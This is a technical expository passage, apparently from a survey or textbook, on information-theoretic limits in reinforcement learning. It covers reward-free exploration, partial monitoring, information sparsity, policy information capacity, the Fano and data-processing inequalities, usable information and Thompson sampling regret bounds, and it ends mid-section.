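If a learner can get information from trajectories, it can start learning before anyone has decided what to reward. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many episodes this takes. Their environment has S states (situations the learner can be in) and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. In an exploration phase, the learner moves around and records which states follow which actions, but receives no rewards. It is then given a reward function and must compute, without further exploration, a policy whose expected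 return (the sum of the rewards in an episode) is within ε of the best possible. During exploration, the learner is trying to learn the transition probabilities, and all its information about them comes from trajectories.

For each state and time step, the algorithm defines its own reward, which is 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then runs policies chosen at random from all those it found, records the trajectories and estimates the transition probabilities from them. It can ignore states that are very hard to reach. If no policy reaches a state more than once in a million episodes, errors in that state's estimated transition probabilities hardly change the expected return of any policy.

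The number of episodes this requires grows as S²A/ε², ignoring episode length and logarithmic factors, and Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better. With a reward function fixed in advance, the number grows only as SA/ε². In an environment with 100 states, preparing for every possible reward therefore takes roughly 100 times as many episodes as preparing for one. There are about S²A transition probabilities to estimate at each step, and a learner with a single goal doesn't need to estimate them all accurately.

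Leaving out the reward doesn't always make learning harder. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) concerns linear Markov decision processes, in which a fixed list of features describes each state and action, and transitions and rewards are linear in those features. The hardest problems in this class are already so demanding with a known reward that removing it adds no fundamental difficulty.

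Jin and colleagues also remark that learning the rewards usually adds little to the experience that reinforcement learning requires. A learner that has tried every action in every reachable state often enough to know where each leads has also seen enough rewards to know what reward each gives.

### Rewards that nobody shows the learner

In *partial monitoring*, the learner earns a reward in every round but sees only a signal, not the reward itself. It knows in advance how signals and rewards depend on its action and on a hidden outcome. It learns about the outcomes only from the signals, which count as part of the trajectory.

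Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) give a simplified spam filter as an example in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*. The filter labels each message "spam", "not spam" or "don't know". A wrong guess incurs a loss of 1 and a correct guess incurs none, but the filter gets no feedback on whether its guess was correct. "Don't know" incurs a loss of c and reveals whether the message was spam. If c is zero, the filter can always choose "don't know" and has no regret. If c is above zero but no more than 1/2, the smallest regret it can guarantee over n rounds grows roughly as √n. If c is more than 1/2, it grows as n^(2/3). Without the "don't know" option, it grows in proportion to n.

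The threshold is 1/2 because always guessing the more common kind of message loses at most 1/2 per round on average. If c, the loss from answering "don't know", is below 1/2, that answer is the best choice whenever the share of spam lies between c and 1 − c. The filter can therefore ask only when the label is uncertain and lose little by doing so. If c is above 1/2, every question loses at least c − 1/2 more than guessing would.

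Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that every game with finitely many actions, outcomes and signals falls into one of these four classes, which researchers call trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. Their proof holds even if an opponent secretly fixes all the outcomes beforehand. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the classes by how much regret a player incurs to gather information. There is nothing to learn in a trivial game, gathering information adds little regret in an easy game and a lot in a hard game, and the information that would identify the best action is unavailable in a hopeless game. If a game lasts eight times as long, the unavoidable regret grows by a factor of about 2.8 in the easy class, 4 in the hard class and 8 in the hopeless class.

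Bandit problems are the special case of partial monitoring in which the signal is the reward. In *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making*, Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) use a problem called apple tasting to show how the two can differ. A seller can taste an apple to find out whether it is rotten, but then can't sell it. If the seller sells it untasted, it might be rotten, and the seller never finds out. Two standard bandit strategies, optimism (picking the action with the best plausible reward) and posterior sampling, fail in some games of this kind because they choose only actions that might turn out to be the best. They never choose an action whose only merit is the information it provides. Kirschner and colleagues show that information-directed sampling, which weighs an action's expected loss against the information it provides, achieves close to the best possible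 growth rate of regret in every game with finitely many actions.

The same problem arises when actions have lasting consequences. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) adds a "monitor" that determines at each step whether the learner sees its reward. If a human supervisor goes home, for example, the task stays the same but the learner stops seeing its rewards. Sometimes the learner can make them visible again, perhaps by pressing a button or carrying a special item.

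Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the learner does. In an example from Kazemipour and colleagues, going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the learner can never see which. An optimistic learner would keep going left forever. Their algorithm is optimistic about rewards it has seen, but not often enough, and assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen. Pessimism alone could make it give up too early on rewards that are merely hard to see, so it also spends part of its time trying to observe each reward at least once. In the example, it ends up going for the gold, which is the best outcome it can guarantee.

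Hidden rewards differ from rare ones. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example with two coins, whose values the learner can see only after pushing a button. An optimistic learner assumes that both coins are worth the maximum and takes the nearer one, which is the smaller. A visible penalty at every step, proportional to the learner's distance from the large coin, doesn't help. The penalties are frequent and favor moving toward the large coin, but the small coin still looks just as valuable, and taking it ends the penalties sooner.

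### Information sparsity

Researchers often call a task hard because its rewards are sparse, meaning that most steps pay nothing. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong diagnosis. They are concerned with credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions in an episode were responsible for its result. Take any task with sparse rewards and add the same constant to the reward of every step. Now every step pays something, but the best policy is the same as before and no easier to find. (This assumes that all episodes are equally long. If reaching the goal ends the episode, a bonus for every step could teach the learner to stay away from it.)

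Arumugam and colleagues propose to measure the information between actions and results instead:

I(A; Z | S) = E[D(p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s))]

Here S is the state, A the action and Z the return from that point on. The divergence measures how far choosing action a in state s shifts the distribution of returns, and the formula averages it over the states and actions that a given policy produces. A task is ε-information-sparse if this average is at most ε for every policy the learner might start with. Unlike the trajectory and reward information, this quantity treats the environment as fixed and involves no prior over a hidden target.

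Suppose a learner has to open a lock by making ten correct presses in a row, choosing between two keys each time. The state records how many presses the learner has made and whether they were all correct. If only the complete sequence earns a reward, a learner that presses at random succeeds once in 1,024 episodes on average, and I(A; Z | S) is about 0.0011 bits per press. Adding 1 to every reward means the rewards are no longer sparse, but it leaves I(A; Z | S) unchanged. Giving a point for each correct press instead also ends the sparsity, and it raises I(A; Z | S) to about 0.27 bits per press, nearly 250 times as much.

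But more information between actions and returns does not always mean there is more to learn. Suppose one action always pays 1 and another pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. The payoff shows which action the learner took, so if the learner chooses each action with equal probability, actions and returns share one bit of information. Yet both actions have the same average payoff.

The paper by Arumugam and colleagues is theoretical and contains no experiments. They suggest crediting each step with the information it adds about the return, given the steps before it, and leave open how a learning algorithm should use these credits. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adopts their definition as the formal measure of sparsity and separates sparse rewards from delayed ones, since actions can have frequent effects that arrive late. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*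 (2025) defines reward density as the share of possible transitions that give more than the base reward, and likewise concludes that sparse rewards alone don't make a task difficult.

The best experimental support comes from Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. In one task, an agent must find an invisible path across a grid, and each step off the path sends it back to the start. They trained five kinds of neural network with memory, ten times each, and changed only the reward. When the agent was rewarded only for reaching the end, the networks succeeded in 14% to 20% of the test episodes. With a small reward for each step of progress along the path, they succeeded in 26% to 75%. A third scheme gave rewards about as often as the second, but for stepping back onto squares the agent already knew.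 Success fell to between 2% and 7%, although these rewards were too small to change the best policy. They didn't measure bits, but the argument about adding a constant would lead one to expect that such rewards wouldn't help, and here they even did harm, since the networks did worse than when rewarded only at the end.

Others have turned the idea into training methods. *AgentBrew* (2026) starts from recordings of agents using software tools and infers from the outcome what task each recording accomplished. It then uses the chain rule to divide each recording's information about the task among its actions. Actions that failed or repeated earlier ones get little credit. Because the task is inferred from the recording itself, the credit measures how well an action explains what happened, not whether it was a good choice. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026)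 instead credits an information-gathering action by how much it changes the return the agent can achieve.

### Policy information capacity

Arumugam and colleagues look at single actions. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, apply the same idea to whole policies, in order to estimate how hard a task is before anyone trains on it. Let W be the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, drawn at random, and let R be the return of one episode. The policy information capacity, or PIC, is

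I(R; W) = H(R) − H(R | W).

Policy information capacity (PIC) is high when different policies get different returns and each policy gets much the same return every time. Suppose there are eight boxes, one of which holds a prize, and eight policies, each of which always opens its own box. If the prize stays in one place, PIC is 0.544 bits. If it moves to a random box before each episode, all eight policies do equally well on average and PIC is zero.

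Under PIC, a policy that reliably fails is as informative as one that reliably succeeds. Furuta and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), which replaces the return with a yes/no variable for whether the episode was optimal. The variable is "yes" with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r is the return, r_max is the highest possible return and η sets how strict the criterion is.

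To estimate both measures, they drew 1,000 sets of random weights for each of 56 kinds of policy and ran every resulting policy for 1,000 episodes without training. They did this for 12 standard tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated robot walk. For comparison, they estimated how solvable each task is by averaging the scores of many learning algorithms. POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with these scores, compared with 0.37 for the variance of the returns. PIC did less well, and was better at predicting how well pure random search would do. POIC's correlation is impressive for a measure that involves no learning, but it is based on only 12 tasks.

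*Dimensionality Reduction and Prioritized Exploration for Policy Search* (2022) uses the same mutual information for one policy parameter at a time, to find which parameters affect the return and are worth exploring. PIC and POIC have since failed a direct test as measures of difficulty. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested them on simulated robot arms that have to reach a target. One arm had a single 1-metre link, another had a single 1.65-metre link, and the third had two links totalling 1.65 metres. Each arm had a dense reward, based mainly on distance to the target, and a sparse reward, which indicated only whether the arm was at the target. Control theory predicts that the two-link arm is the hardest and the short arm the easiest, and experiments with a standard learning algorithm confirmed this order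 with both rewards.

With the sparse reward, both measures also gave the correct order. With the dense reward, PIC reversed that order and ranked the two-link arm as easiest. POIC ranked the longer single link as easier than the shorter one. It also ranked the two-link arm as easier with the sparse reward than with the dense one, although the learning algorithm could not solve the sparse version without an additional technique.

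Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from using random policies. If good policies are rare, a random sample contains almost none, so the measures describe differences among bad ones. Furuta and colleagues had already named this dependence on the initial distribution as the main limitation of their approach.

The PIC estimator may also have contributed. It sorts returns into 100,000 bins and computes entropies from the counts. A single policy with 500 episodes can fill at most 500 bins, so its estimated entropy cannot exceed 9 bits, while the estimate for all policies together can reach 16.6 bits. If the returns were pure noise, spread evenly over the bins, PIC should be zero, but the estimate would be about 7.6 bits. Dense rewards that vary finely are more prone to this error than sparse rewards, which take only a few values. *A Mutual Information-based Metric for Temporal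 Expressivity and Trainability Estimation* (2025), which measures the information between actions and rewards in quantum computing models, also depends on a good choice of bins, since with a single bin the estimate is zero whatever the rewards are.

Nkhumise and colleagues suggest one remedy: repeat the measurement during training, each time with random variations of the current policy, and average the results. Furuta and colleagues provide some evidence that this could help, since learning in their experiment on a very small task was fastest where POIC was high. But the average would depend on the learning algorithm, and Furuta and colleagues designed their measures to describe a task independently of any algorithm.

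## What does the data-processing inequality forbid, and what does it leave open?

When an episode ends, the learner still has work to do. It may write notes, replay old episodes or train a network on them. Let H be the history, W the learner's final state, meaning everything it keeps (its notes, say, or the weights of its network), and B its later behaviour. If the history is the learner's only evidence about the target, these form a chain:

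θ → H → W → B

In the Markov chain θ → H → W, W depends on the target θ only through the history H. The learner may compute W from H by any method, including a randomized one, as long as the randomness is independent of θ given H. Once H is known, W adds no information about θ, so I(θ; W | H) = 0.

The proof uses the chain rule twice. The information in H and W together is the same whichever of the two comes first:

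I(θ; H) + I(θ; W | H) = I(θ; W) + I(θ; H | W)

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(θ; W) ≤ I(θ; H), which is the data-processing inequality. The same argument applied to the next link gives I(θ; B) ≤ I(θ; W).

The term I(θ; H | W) is the information the learner has discarded. In the eight-box game, four wrong guesses reveal 1 bit. A learner that opens the boxes in numerical order can shorten its history to "four wrong" without losing information, because the tally implies that boxes 1 to 4 are empty. If the learner opened them in a random order and forgot which ones, the same tally retains zero bits.

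Replaying or relabelling old data can't add bits either. A thousand passes over two wrong guesses still yield only 0.415 bits. A learner might use 1,000 rewards to fit a scoring program, then score a million imagined attempts with it. Those scores depend on the target only through the 1,000 rewards, so they contain no more information about the target than the rewards do. A million real attempts could add trajectory information through the environment's responses.

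This work can still be worthwhile, because it can extract information the data already contain. The learner with seven wrong boxes on its list needed only computation to find the eighth, without another reward. The inequality also covers longer chains, such as one in which the learner sees only a proxy reward. In addition, W can never hold more bits than its storage allows, which matters when a language model learns through a small set of added weights.

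### From missing bits to wrong answers

Fano's inequality turns a shortage of bits into a minimum error rate. Suppose there are M equally likely targets and the learner names one, with probability ε of being wrong. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the result by asking how much uncertainty about the target remains for someone who hears the learner's answer. Finding out whether the answer is right resolves at most h(ε) bits. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction ε of the time, at most M − 1 candidates remain. So

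H(θ | answer) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1).

The left side is log₂ M minus the information in the answer, and by the data-processing inequality the answer contains no more information than the history. Rounding h(ε) up to 1 and M − 1 up to M gives the usual form:

ε ≥ 1 − [I(θ; H) + 1] / log₂ M

A learner that must identify one of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) targets from five yes/no rewards alone gets at most 5 bits of information, so its error rate is at least 1 − 6/20, or 70%.

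Counting the learner's possible answers gives a limit almost 10,000 times smaller than Fano's 30%. Once we fix the learner's random choices, its final answer depends only on the rewards. Five yes/no rewards can form only 32 sequences, so the learner can give at most 32 different answers, each correct for one target. Its chance of success is at most 32 in 1,048,576, or 0.003%. This holds for every outcome of the random choices, so it also holds on average.

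The two differ because Fano's inequality uses only the average number of bits, and the number can vary widely between runs. An informant who names the target a quarter of the time and otherwise stays silent also provides 5 bits on average, and the learner then succeeds at least 25% of the time. Any limit that depends only on the average has to allow for this case. But the informant has more than a million possible messages, while there are only 32 possible reward sequences. An outcome with probability p can reveal at most log₂(1/p) bits, so a reward sequence that reveals all 20 bits can occur at most once in 1,048,576 runs. The learner does best by gaining 5 bits every time, which leaves it guessing among 32,768 candidates.

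If each reward only says whether one complete answer is right, the limit is lower still. Yueksel (2026), in *Verification with Transfer*, follows the run in which every check fails. After n checks the learner has tried n answers and can name one more, so it can cover at most n + 1 targets. The table gives the highest possible chance of success under each limit:

| Yes/no rewards | Fano | Counting reward sequences | Checks of complete answers |
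|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 0.003% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 15 | 80% | 3.1% | 0.0015% |
| 19 | 100% | 50% | 0.0019% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 0.002% |

Fano's inequality is more useful for estimating how many rewards a reliable learner needs. For a 5% error rate, it requires at least 18, close to the 20 that counting requires. It also works for real-valued rewards and camera images, which have too many possible values to count, and it accounts for noise, which counting ignores. If 10% of the rewards are wrong, 20 rewards carry at most 10.6 bits, so Fano's inequality limits success to 58%, while counting still allows 100%.

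Scarlett and Cevher also give a version for learners that only need to get close to the target. If each answer is good enough for at most N of the M targets, log₂(M/N) replaces log₂ M. With N = 1,024 and five rewards, Fano's inequality gives an error rate of at least 40%, while counting gives at least about 97%.

### When the learner chooses its own data

Fano's inequality still holds when the learner picks each action based on earlier rewards, provided that H includes the actions. Scarlett and Cevher apply it to group testing, where each test reports whether a pool of items contains at least one defective item. Finding k defective items among p takes at least roughly k log₂(p/k) bits. For 10 defective items among 10,240, that means at least about 190 tests if 10% of the results are wrong. This bound is the same whether the tester fixes all the pools in advance or chooses each one after seeing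 the previous results.

The classical method is harder to apply to many interactive problems. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) identifies three weaknesses. First, the method's standard form assumes that the learner has no influence on the data. Second, it needs the mutual information between the target and the whole run, which depends on every choice the learner makes and is often too complicated to calculate. Third, it requires that no single decision be good for two different targets. This requirement is natural when the learner has to identify the target, but less so when it seeks reward, since two diners with different favourites may both enjoy the same dish.

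Their interactive Fano method compares real runs with imaginary ones. It starts with a reference distribution for complete runs that has no connection to the true target. Chen and colleagues call data from this distribution "ghost data". Let ρ be the probability that a ghost run happens to count as a success for a randomly drawn target, and let s be the learner's real probability of success. If s is above ρ, the data-processing inequality for divergences gives

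d(s, ρ) ≤ average of D(real run ‖ ghost run),

where the average is over targets and d is the divergence between two yes/no events with probabilities s and ρ. In words, a learner can beat luck only to the extent that real runs differ from ghost runs. If the ghost distribution is the average of the real runs over all targets, the right side is the mutual information and the classical method returns.

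Chen and colleagues can, however, choose other ghost data and other measures of distance. In the earlier example with 1,048,576 targets and five checks of complete answers, suppose the ghost game always replies "wrong". A learner in that game names the target by luck with probability 1 in 1,048,576. A real run differs from a ghost run only if one of the five checks hits the target, which happens with probability at most 5 in 1,048,576. The real chance of success is therefore at most 6 in 1,048,576, the same as Yueksel's count. The distance used here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With the classical choice of ghost data and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the limit would be about 30 in 1,048,576.

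The method also replaces the strict condition about decisions, so a decision that would suit many targets no longer invalidates the proof if the learner would rarely make it. This is because ρ depends on the decisions this learner would make on the ghost data.

In a linear bandit, an option's average payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner doesn't know the weights. The number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best payoff grows as d²/ε². An earlier general method, the decision-estimation coefficient, measured how hard it is to explore but left out the difficulty of estimating many unknowns at once, and its lower bound on the number of rounds grew only as d/ε². With 100 features, that bound was too low by a factor of about 100. Chen and colleagues add a measure of how hard it is to estimate a near-optimal decision, the fractional covering number. They use it to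 determine which bandit problems a learner can solve in a finite number of rounds, although their upper and lower bounds on that number can still differ exponentially.

### A version for rewards

Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, prove a data-processing inequality for expected total reward rather than for bits of information. The best policy that uses the raw history achieves at least as much expected total reward as the best policy that uses only a processed version of it.

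A learner with the raw history can run the processing itself and make the same decisions as a learner that sees only the processed history. If the processing uses a random number, the first learner can fix that number at its best value, which does at least as well as the average over all values. Because actions affect which data arrive later, Gouverneur and colleagues make this replacement one step at a time.

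In the eight-box game, suppose the prize stays in place and pays 1 each time the learner opens the right box. Over two rounds, a learner that remembers the first round can earn 0.375 on average, compared with 0.25 for one that forgets it and 2 for one that knows the location from the start. Gouverneur and colleagues call the gap between 2 and 0.375 the minimum Bayesian regret, the loss that even the best policy suffers because it starts without knowing where the prize is.

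These results explicitly ignore limits on computation, so the best policy may take far too long to calculate. A chess player with one evening to prepare may well do better with a good summary than with ten thousand game records, even though the records contain everything in the summary.

### What the chain assumes

The chain applies only if the target reaches the learner through H and by no other route. Real learning systems often have other routes.

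The prior includes everything the learner knows before its first reward. A language model that has read much of the internet may already give good answers at that point, and those answers are no measure of how many bits the rewards provided. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) shows how much the starting point matters. For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, let R₀ be the best expected reward without any observation and R the best with one. The paper proves that d(R, R₀) cannot exceed the information in the observation, whatever the control program and however much computation it uses. An observation with 0.544 bits of information therefore limits R to about 0.48 if R₀ is 1/8, and to about 0.90 if R₀ is 1/2.

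During learning, information can also come from sources other than the rewards, such as error messages, search results or practice on related tasks. Yueksel considers a learner that needs a 20-bit answer with certainty. It may need 1,048,575 checks if it uses checks alone, but ten well-chosen bits from easier, related tasks reduce this to 1,023. Counting only the checks would make it seem that the learner had beaten the limit. Yueksel also counts a helpful source's choice of what to reveal, because a teacher who knows the answer and selects exercises accordingly reveals information about it through the selection.

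The people who run the training can also add information when they try different settings, save versions of the model along the way (checkpoints) and keep the one that scores best on separate data. Those data affect W without appearing in the learner's own history. Choosing one of 64 checkpoints can add as many as 6 bits. In the example with five rewards, that could raise the highest possible chance of success from 32 to 2,048 in 1,048,576. Ten such choices could add as many as 60 bits, more than the rewards provide in many small experiments.

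The last link can also fail if the system can search the web after training, because it may then learn things about the target that its final state did not contain.

These cases are all consistent with the theorem. In each, information about the target can bypass H. The limit applies again if H includes the missing data, but in practice nobody may have recorded them.

### Bits that take work to use

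A learner can sometimes find the answer by computation alone, as with a mathematics problem, though thinking can't reveal which of several boxes holds a prize. If the problem has a definite answer, a reasoner with unlimited time can work it out, so for that reasoner the answer has zero entropy and a reward contains no information about it. A student who makes a hesitant attempt is still unsure of the answer, and so learns something from hearing "correct".

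Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Shannon's theory in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, using the example of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short, but the trained network stores megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and strategy. By Shannon's measure, the learner has gained almost no information, because all of this knowledge follows from the rules. They blame the assumption that the observer has unlimited computation.

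Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a measure without that assumption. It starts from a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average penalty, −log₂ of the probability given to the true value of Y, that any rule in V achieves when it sees X. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest penalty without X. The usable information, or V-information, is

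I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the observer can always ignore X, so usable information is never negative.

A small example is the game in which a lamp shows the learner when to reverse the answer. If the learner always opens box 1 first, the lamp and the answer together contain 0.544 bits about the prize. A learner whose rules can use either one but cannot combine them has zero usable bits. A simple program that undoes the reversal raises the usable information to 0.544 bits without any new data.

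Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages as their main example. With a known public key, unlimited computation can turn the encrypted text into plain text and back, so both contain the same mutual information about, say, the message's topic. But for a program that can only process ordinary language, decryption increases the usable information from almost none to a lot.

Learned features can do the same for images, and Xu and colleagues also measured the effect in videos of moving digits. If the motion is deterministic, every pair of frames has the same mutual information. But for one image-prediction network, frames close together had more usable information about each other than frames further apart. They could use this to order frames that were fewer than nine steps apart.

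A learner can have information about a target and still fail to use it, and this failure can appear abruptly as the problem grows. Yueksel gave a small neural network the answers to related tasks. Each answer indicated whether a selection of hidden binary digits had an odd or even sum. With five hidden digits, the network used all the information these answers provided about the target, but with 11 it used none within its training budget.

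### Does this break the inequality?

Xu and colleagues write that usable information violates the data-processing inequality, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) repeats the claim. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, on the grounds that processing only makes existing information more usable. *Data Checklist* has the better description, at least for a target such as the prize's location. The theorem is about mutual information, which processing never increases. Usable information is a different quantity, and as long as the observer can use the correct prior, mutual information still limits it. The observer then starts with a penalty of exactly H(θ), and no rule can bring it below H(θ | X). For any processing t of the history, therefore,

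I_V(t(H) → θ) ≤ I(θ; t(H)) ≤ I(θ; H).

Computation can bring a learner closer to this ceiling but cannot raise it.

In a blog post, Nottingham also defends the inequality by arguing that information enters through the choice of processing function, which someone had to learn from data. A language model's internal features make text easier to classify only because the model was first trained on an enormous amount of other text. Pimentel and Cotterell give an example in which subtracting a distribution's true mean makes the data more useful. Nottingham objects that a learner wouldn't know the true mean. Both replies are convincing, because the extra data should be counted as part of the history or the prior.

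The defence is weaker for decryption. Nottingham argues that someone who tries every key needs to know the language to recognise the plain text. But in a public-key system such as RSA, the public key determines the private key, so an observer with enough time can calculate the private key and decrypt the message without knowing any language. The lamp game needs no outside data either, because its rules are enough to undo the reversal.

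Mathematics is the harder case because the ceiling no longer applies. One example is finding the last digit of the smaller prime factor of a number of about 600 digits that is the product of two random primes of similar length. The digit can be 1, 3, 7 or 9, all about equally likely even given the last digit of the product. No publicly known method finds it in a reasonable time, so a limited learner is missing 2 bits. A yes/no reward for one guess provides 0.811 usable bits, although the mutual information given the number is zero. The ceiling assumes that the observer can use the correct prior, which here would mean already knowing the answer. The calculation also needs a large collection of such numbers, because for a single number V could contain a rule that outputs the right digit by luck, which would make the measured missing information zero.

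More computation doesn't always create something to learn. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on three cellular automata, simple programs that repeatedly update a row of cells according to each cell's neighbours. Given a random row of 64 cells, each model had to predict the row after 48 updates. The models soon predicted rule 15 perfectly, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54. Finzi and colleagues measure the difference with "epiplexity", the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a time limit, where the total includes both the program and whatever it fails to predict. Only rule 54 had high epiplexity. They warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure it measures will help with any particular task.

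A limit in usable bits also applies only to the chosen set of rules. Xu and colleagues tested techniques for hiding a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from a prediction program. On three datasets, the techniques worked well against the type of program they had trained against but failed against other types. Similarly, a learner that acquires better methods can use bits it could not use before.

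Counting reward sequences still gives a limit, though a weaker one, without a prior or any assumption about computation. Once a learner's randomness and all its other inputs are fixed, five yes/no rewards can lead to at most 32 final states, however long it computes. Those 32 states will almost always miss a prize hidden in one of 1,048,576 boxes, but if the target is a mathematical answer, the learner may have worked it out by reasoning, so that all 32 states contain it.

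## How many bits does it take to act well?

A learner that lacks the information to act well loses reward while it collects more. The loss depends on how many bits it needs to act well, which can be far fewer than the environment contains, and on how much reward it gives up to gain each bit.

### Regret and the information ratio

Let A* be the best action, meaning the one with the highest average reward in the true environment, and let Aₜ be the action the learner takes in round t. The expected regret over T rounds is

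Regret(T) = E[Σₜ (R(A*) − R(Aₜ))],

an average over the prior, the noise and the learner's own random choices. Suppose the prize in the eight-box game stays in place and pays 1 each time the learner opens its box. A learner that never repeats a wrong box opens 3.5 wrong boxes on average, so its regret is 3.5 however long the game lasts.

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, linked regret to information through the information ratio:

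Γₜ = (expected regret in round t)² / (expected information about A* gained in round t)

The first guess in the box game has an expected regret of 7/8 and yields 0.544 bits of information on average, so the ratio of squared regret to information is about 1.41. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly the regret per bit. A learner with a low ratio loses a lot of reward only in rounds where it also learns a lot.

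The definition squares the regret because the evidence from a pull shrinks with the square of the gap between two arms. Squaring keeps the ratio about the same for small and large gaps.

Now suppose the ratio never exceeds some number Γ, and let Iₜ be the information gained in round t. By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret in that round is at most √(Γ·Iₜ). Adding up the rounds gives

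Regret(T) ≤ √Γ · Σₜ √Iₜ.

For a fixed total of information, the sum of the square roots is largest when every round provides the same amount. This is a case of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and it gives

Σₜ √Iₜ ≤ √(T · Σₜ Iₜ).

By the accumulation formula, the expected information from all rounds adds up to I(A*; history), which cannot exceed H(A*), the entropy of the best action under the prior. The result is Russo and Van Roy's bound:

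Regret(T) ≤ √(Γ · H(A*) · T)

The derivation works for any learner, but it is useful only if the learner's Γ is known to be small. Russo and Van Roy prove that Γ is small for Thompson sampling, the usual name for posterior sampling in bandit problems. In this method, which dates from 1933, the learner acts on a random draw from its beliefs, so it picks each action with exactly the probability it assigns to that action being best.

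Because the learner's choice and the true best action have the same distribution, the learner's expected regret depends on the difference between each arm's mean reward when it is the best arm and its mean reward overall. There is no expected regret unless these two means differ for some arm, and then that arm's rewards are evidence about which arm is best. The learner therefore gains information whenever it risks losing reward. By Pinsker's inequality, if rewards lie within a range of width 1, the squared difference between the two means is at most half the divergence between the two reward distributions, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Summing over K arms gives Γ ≤ K/2.

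### Ten arms and 10,000 rounds

With ten arms, Γ is at most 5 per nat. If each arm is equally likely to be best, H(A*) is 3.32 bits, or 2.30 nats. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound on total loss is then √(5 × 2.30 × 10,000), or about 339, which is an average of at most 0.034 per round. Over 40,000 rounds, the bound on total loss doubles, so the bound per round halves.

A hint that leaves two equally likely candidates reduces the entropy to 0.69 nats and the bound to about 186. Thompson sampling then never pulls the other eight arms, so Γ needs to cover only two arms, which makes it at most 1 and the bound about 83. The table also shows two other cases for the same 10,000 rounds:

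| What the learner knows or sees | Γ at most | H(A*), nats | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely arms | 5 | 2.30 | 339 |
| A hint that leaves two candidates | 5 | 0.69 | 186 |
| The same hint, with Γ for two arms | 1 | 0.69 | 83 |
| One arm 91% likely to be best, the others 1% each | 5 | 0.50 | 158 |
| Ten equally likely arms, all rewards visible in every round | 0.5 | 2.30 | 107 |

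Γ also falls when one option's reward is evidence about the others. In a linear bandit with d features, Γ is at most d/2 however many options there are. With five features and 1,000 options, each equally likely to be the best, the regret bound over 10,000 rounds is about 416, compared with about 5,900 if the learner had to treat the options as unrelated.

These figures assume that rewards lie within a range of width 1, that the environment doesn't change and that the learner's prior is correct. They can be far above the actual regret, as with the eight boxes over 100 rounds, where the bound is about 29 and the actual regret is 3.5. The growth with √T is realistic for noisy problems in which the best arm is only slightly better than the rest, because the learner keeps pulling the wrong arms for a long time.

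### Buying information with regret

As in the apple-tasting problem, Thompson sampling never gives up reward purely to learn. Suppose the box game has a ninth action, an inspection that pays nothing but reveals where the prize is. Inspecting has an expected regret of 1 and provides 3 bits, so its ratio of squared regret to information is 0.33, compared with 1.41 for opening a box. Thompson sampling never inspects, because inspecting can't be the best action, and its expected total regret is 3.5.

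Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced later in 2014, chooses in each round the action, or random mix of actions, with the lowest information ratio. Here it inspects once, which loses 1 and reveals the answer. With 1,024 boxes, it still loses 1, while Thompson sampling loses 511.5 on average. Information-directed sampling minimises the ratio in every round, so any limit on Γ that holds for Thompson sampling under all beliefs also holds for it, as does the resulting regret bound.

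However, the method is based on only one round of lookahead, so it can undervalue an observation that becomes informative only when combined with a later one, such as the lamp that shows whether the game reverses its answers. It also requires calculating how much each action would reveal, whereas Thompson sampling needs only a random draw from the learner's beliefs.

### Does more information go with less regret, or more?

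An upper bound leaves open how much regret is unavoidable. Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound that depended on the prior, and Shufaro and colleagues set out to provide some, using Fano's inequality for the first of these two results. Both are for K arms and T rounds, and both leave out constant factors:

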